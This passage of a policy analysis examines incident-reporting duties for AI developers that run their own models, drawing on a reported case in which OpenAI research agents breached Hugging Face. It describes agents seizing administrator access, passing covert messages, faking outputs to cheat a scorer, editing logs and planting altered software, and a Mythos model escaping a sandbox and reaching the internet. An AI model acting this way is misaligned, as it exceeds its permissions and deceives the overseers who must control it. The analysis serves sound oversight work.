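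They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They note that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools. About half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A real worm like the one in the University of Toronto demonstration could spread without any frontier developer having information to report.

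Computing power still has advantages as a test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas a model's autonomy depends on what each customer connects to it. Wider coverage would also bring in many small firms. If 200,000 agent tools were in use and 1% of them produced one reportable event a year, the authority would receive 2,000 reports a year, more than twice as many as from the five large developers in the earlier illustration. Few of these small firms would have staff who could investigate a model. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file, and a short form would help, but the authority would have to do more of the analysis.

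Legislators could keep the computing test for developers and give operators a narrower duty to report specific events. For example, they could require any business to report when its agent enters someone else's system without permission. The firm with the invoice agent could comply without knowing how many operations were used to train the model or who trained it.

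## What changes when the developer runs its own model

When a customer runs a model, the company that sees an event is often not the one that must report it. When a developer trains a model, tests it internally or uses it for its own work, the same company sees the event and must report it, so no information has to pass between firms. But there is also no second company to notice a problem and complain about it.

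### Full records and the power to stop

OpenAI had far more evidence about the Hugging Face breach than a developer would normally have about an event at a customer's office. It had records of the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says in its technical report that it searched millions of earlier runs for similar behaviour.

The company could also stop the agents itself, whereas a developer that had published the weights could not have stopped agents running on other people's machines. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down every run involving that family of models, though it found one more version on 29 July.

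The developer is also clearly responsible for reporting, and it cannot blame a slow customer, a late evaluator or a missing contract clause.

### From setting the limit to reporting the breach

A developer that runs its own model sets the limit, monitors whether the model stays within it, classifies any breach and decides whether to report it. A mistake at one step usually carries through to the next.

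A developer that runs its own model may never have written down the limit that the model exceeds. In May, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. If a company has no written rule about such notes, its staff may find them odd without regarding them as a breach. An outside customer would at least have its own idea of what the agent was supposed to do.

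The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to define the security boundaries and scope of action for each agent. Under a reporting duty, the operator should set these limits before the run starts and record the date, because a company that sets them afterwards can choose limits that allow whatever the agent did.

When a developer runs its own model, it may not have its monitors switched on. OpenAI already monitored its models' chains of thought, but mainly where staff used the models for coding, not in research runs. The company says the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this assessment itself, with hindsight, so it may be too favourable. Still, the company had monitors of this general kind and was not using them fully where it tested hacking, and outsiders had no way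 of knowing that.

When a developer runs its own model, staff may label a breach as a test result. On 27 June a security tool warned OpenAI that agents were scanning its internal network. The responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that the run could continue. The explanation was easy to accept because such a test is meant to produce hacking. But agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store the day before, and OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

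The line is even harder to draw when a test invites an escape. KQED describes an April test of Anthropic's Mythos model, then at an early stage, in which a researcher dared it to escape from a sealed system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The escape was a test result, but the route to the internet went beyond the challenge, and a company that recorded only "escape successful" would omit it.

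A company's classification also shapes what the public hears. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI presented the breach as an isolated event and said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. OpenAI's August report described unauthorised internet access in May. It also described agents from a different internal model that regained administrator access on 19 July, using material the earlier agents had left behind. The July statement may have been honest, since the investigation had barely begun, but nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

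Finally, the company decides when it "discovered" the event. Suppose California required developers to report the takeover of 26 June within 15 days of discovery. If the alert of 27 June counted as discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 12 July, during the breach of Hugging Face. If only the finding of 5 July counted, it would have had until 20 July, a week after the breach ended. Under a 72-hour rule, the deadlines would have been 30 June and 8 July, both before the breach began.

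Legislators could start the period when the company had enough information to recognise the event, even if the employee on call misread it. They could also require the report to list earlier alerts about the same agents. An official could then see whether a company that claimed to have discovered an event on 5 July had seen signs of it since June.

### The victim as the only independent witness

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and its records, which OpenAI could not have altered, later helped establish who was responsible. Besides the stolen credentials that both companies recognised, Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package store and an outside account that the agents had used to store files.

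When an agent enters a business's system, the business can check the agent's account against its own log, as TechRadar's contributor recommends. But if the agent stays inside the developer's network, the developer owns both the agent's log and the system's log.

One of OpenAI's own near-misses shows the difference. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to plant altered software in OpenAI's package store under the name of a trusted program, and it succeeded. If one of OpenAI's test machines had then loaded the program, the agent could have run its own commands on that machine. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. No outsider could have seen the substitution, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to describe it.

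About half of the roughly 30 accounts that developers disclosed between July and October involved an outside party, according to the TechRadar article. Events that involved no outside party probably make up a larger share of all events than of disclosed ones, because a company has less reason to disclose an event that nobody else can reveal.

### What the law requires before release

SB 53 applies before a developer releases anything, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents that occur during training, tests and internal use. Most of the events described here would still not have to be reported, because they don't meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

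OpenAI designed its ExploitGym test to measure hacking, not deception, so SB 53's exception for evaluations probably would not cover the agents' attempts to disguise their cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents learned to appear to run one command while running another. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false outputs produced this way.

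But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring", and it says that the false outputs never affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But SB 53 refers to deception used "to subvert" controls, which suggests that a failed attempt could be enough. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether to report, and if it decided not to, possibly no one else would consider the question.

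SB 53's main provision on internal use requires large frontier developers to send the state periodic summaries of their risk assessments. The law also requires their published frameworks to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and how they review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

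Such a summary describes the developer's assessment rather than specific events. OpenAI could have told the state in June that it considered a catastrophe from internal use unlikely, without mentioning that its agents were leaving one another messages. The law does not define "internal use", so a developer might argue that a model still in training is not in use. Officials must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them, which protects trade secrets but leaves few people able to spot an omission.

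The public may learn nothing. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so it might never have had to publish a transparency report on that model.

Other American rules leave a similar gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, concludes that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing unless it causes a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This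 rule could apply to Anthropic once it sells shares, but a contained near-miss will rarely be material, and the company itself decides whether it is.

EU law is less clear about this stage. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Yet Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from development as well as use. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, so this duty can apply before release.

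These provisions fit together best if a provider's duties cover the development of a model it later puts on the EU market, but not a research model it keeps to itself. One of the Act's recitals supports this reading, stating that a model does not count as on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

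Companies that sign the Code of Practice make further commitments. They agree to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission's guidelines treat as starting with the main training run, and to keep their incident records for at least five years. An incident must still involve harm to count as serious, and the Code cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover.

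In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was already selling one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. If EU law did require a report, the duty may have arisen from this model's small share of the activity.

### Preserved evidence

Outsiders can check a contained near-miss only if the developer has kept the evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep their agents' logs. In their voluntary practices, the US agencies advise operators to preserve model weights and the environments in which they trained, tested or deployed the model, to the extent needed for an investigation.

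There is no settled standard for what to record. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted systems to capture agents' reasoning and operators to keep detailed records of their models, data sources, agents, accounts and suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk reports that NIST may update its log management guidance to cover model lifecycle events and forensic evidence.

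The logs also need protection from tampering. OpenAI's agents edited some action logs they could reach, though the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. A reporting law would also have to consider the company's employees, who might be tempted to alter an embarrassing record.

The developer could calculate a short code from each day's log and send it to the authority. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so an investigator could detect tampering even though the authority never held the log's contents. The code would not reveal events that the developer failed to log.

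### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research is the best example so far of outsiders investigating a developer that runs its own model. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's opening statement. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, and they stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

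| | Within the investigation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7–13 July | Earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| Subject | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together | Safeguards, the full extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and conversations with staff | The main model, which the investigators could not question |
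| Publication | Their own report | OpenAI's report, which they did not see beforehand or verify |

Greenblatt's first-hand account puts virtually all the data between 7 and 13 July, although Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also gives the July dates and reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at that week.

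The investigators learned a great deal about the agents but could say little about OpenAI. They established that agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within about four hours, and that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The 27 June decision to let the test continue was outside both the agreed period and the agreed subject of the investigation. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but did not address OpenAI's "organizational failures".

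Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quoted further details from the full report. OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. It also paid for about $400,000 of AI model use, because the team needed AI to read so many transcripts. The team relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach.

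In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators had no evidence that either reviewer was covering for the agents. But an investigator who depends on the developer's model may miss the same things it does, so a law should let investigators choose another company's model.

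The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to go further by logging all such incidents and investigating the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would try to determine what motivated the model and how its training produced that motive. METR would prefer that independent researchers do this work or at least review it. To trace the motive to training, investigators would need the records from May that OpenAI left out of the August investigation.

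### Embedded evaluators, audits and staff

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works continuously inside the company. An evaluator who saw alerts as they arrived could have questioned the 27 June decision while the test was still running. The FRONTIER Act and California's November recommendations would both bring in licensed organisations to assess developers continuously, and these organisations could serve as embedded evaluators.

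The evaluator would need permission to contact the authority without asking the developer first. Otherwise, its criticism might reach only the developer. Who can dismiss the evaluator also matters, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for fees or access has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pressures it.

An auditor visits less often and checks whether the company follows its own procedures. SB 53 does not require an audit, but one could test self-classification with little work. Suppose a developer's staff have dismissed 1,000 alerts, 5% of them wrongly. An auditor who rereads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If staff wrongly dismissed only 0.5%, the chance falls to about 26%. A small sample can therefore reveal frequent mistakes but will probably miss rare ones, which may matter more.

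OpenAI already had other forms of review. The security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings, and a committee of its foundation's board oversaw the work. However, OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and the committee belongs to the organisation under review. Both can improve an investigation, but neither is required to report its findings to the state.

Employees may know more than any of these outsiders. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May knew more about them than the leaders responsible for incident response did in early July. Whistleblower protection would not have solved this, because a team that believes its colleagues are handling a problem has no reason to go to the Attorney General. OpenAI is now setting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they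 cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Whether developer-operators should report more

The lack of an outside customer is also a reason for a lower reporting threshold. Suppose the invoice agent submits a forbidden payment and the firm's approval step stops it. If the firm is a customer, it may complain to the developer or warn other businesses. If the agent works in the developer's own finance department, only the developer knows about the payment, and it sells the agent. A law could therefore require developers to report near-misses from their own use of their agents, even if customers would not have to report the same events.

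Developers that run their own models also run the ones outsiders know least about, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The US agencies wrote their practices particularly for such systems. GovAI's brief proposes extending near-miss reporting to training, evaluation and internal use. Setting a lower threshold at those stages would go further than the brief.

The change would help most with a developer that acts in good faith but tends to give itself the benefit of the doubt, because fewer reports would depend on whether an event was "significant". It would not stop a dishonest developer, which could hide a minor breach as easily as a serious one.

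Developers can reply that tests exist to provoke failures. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of the total, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The hardest tasks brought out behaviour that easier ones might have left hidden. If developers had to report every instance of such behaviour, they could reduce their paperwork by setting easier tests, and they would then know less about their models at release. It would also be odd to have a stricter rule for tests in a sealed laboratory than for a product that millions use.

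This reply is strong for anything an agent does inside the test but weak once the agent leaves it. A developer could record before each test which behaviour it wants to provoke and which systems the agents may reach. In the Mythos example, the record would have listed the escape and the message but not the route to the wider internet, so only that step would have been reportable.

A company could avoid reporting by listing every behaviour it could think of, so the exemption should never cover a real system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The developer would have to report any crossing into such a system promptly, even if it did no damage. Events that stayed inside the developer's network, such as the altered program that no machine loaded, could go into the periodic summaries that large developers already send to California, if an auditor could compare the summaries with the logs.
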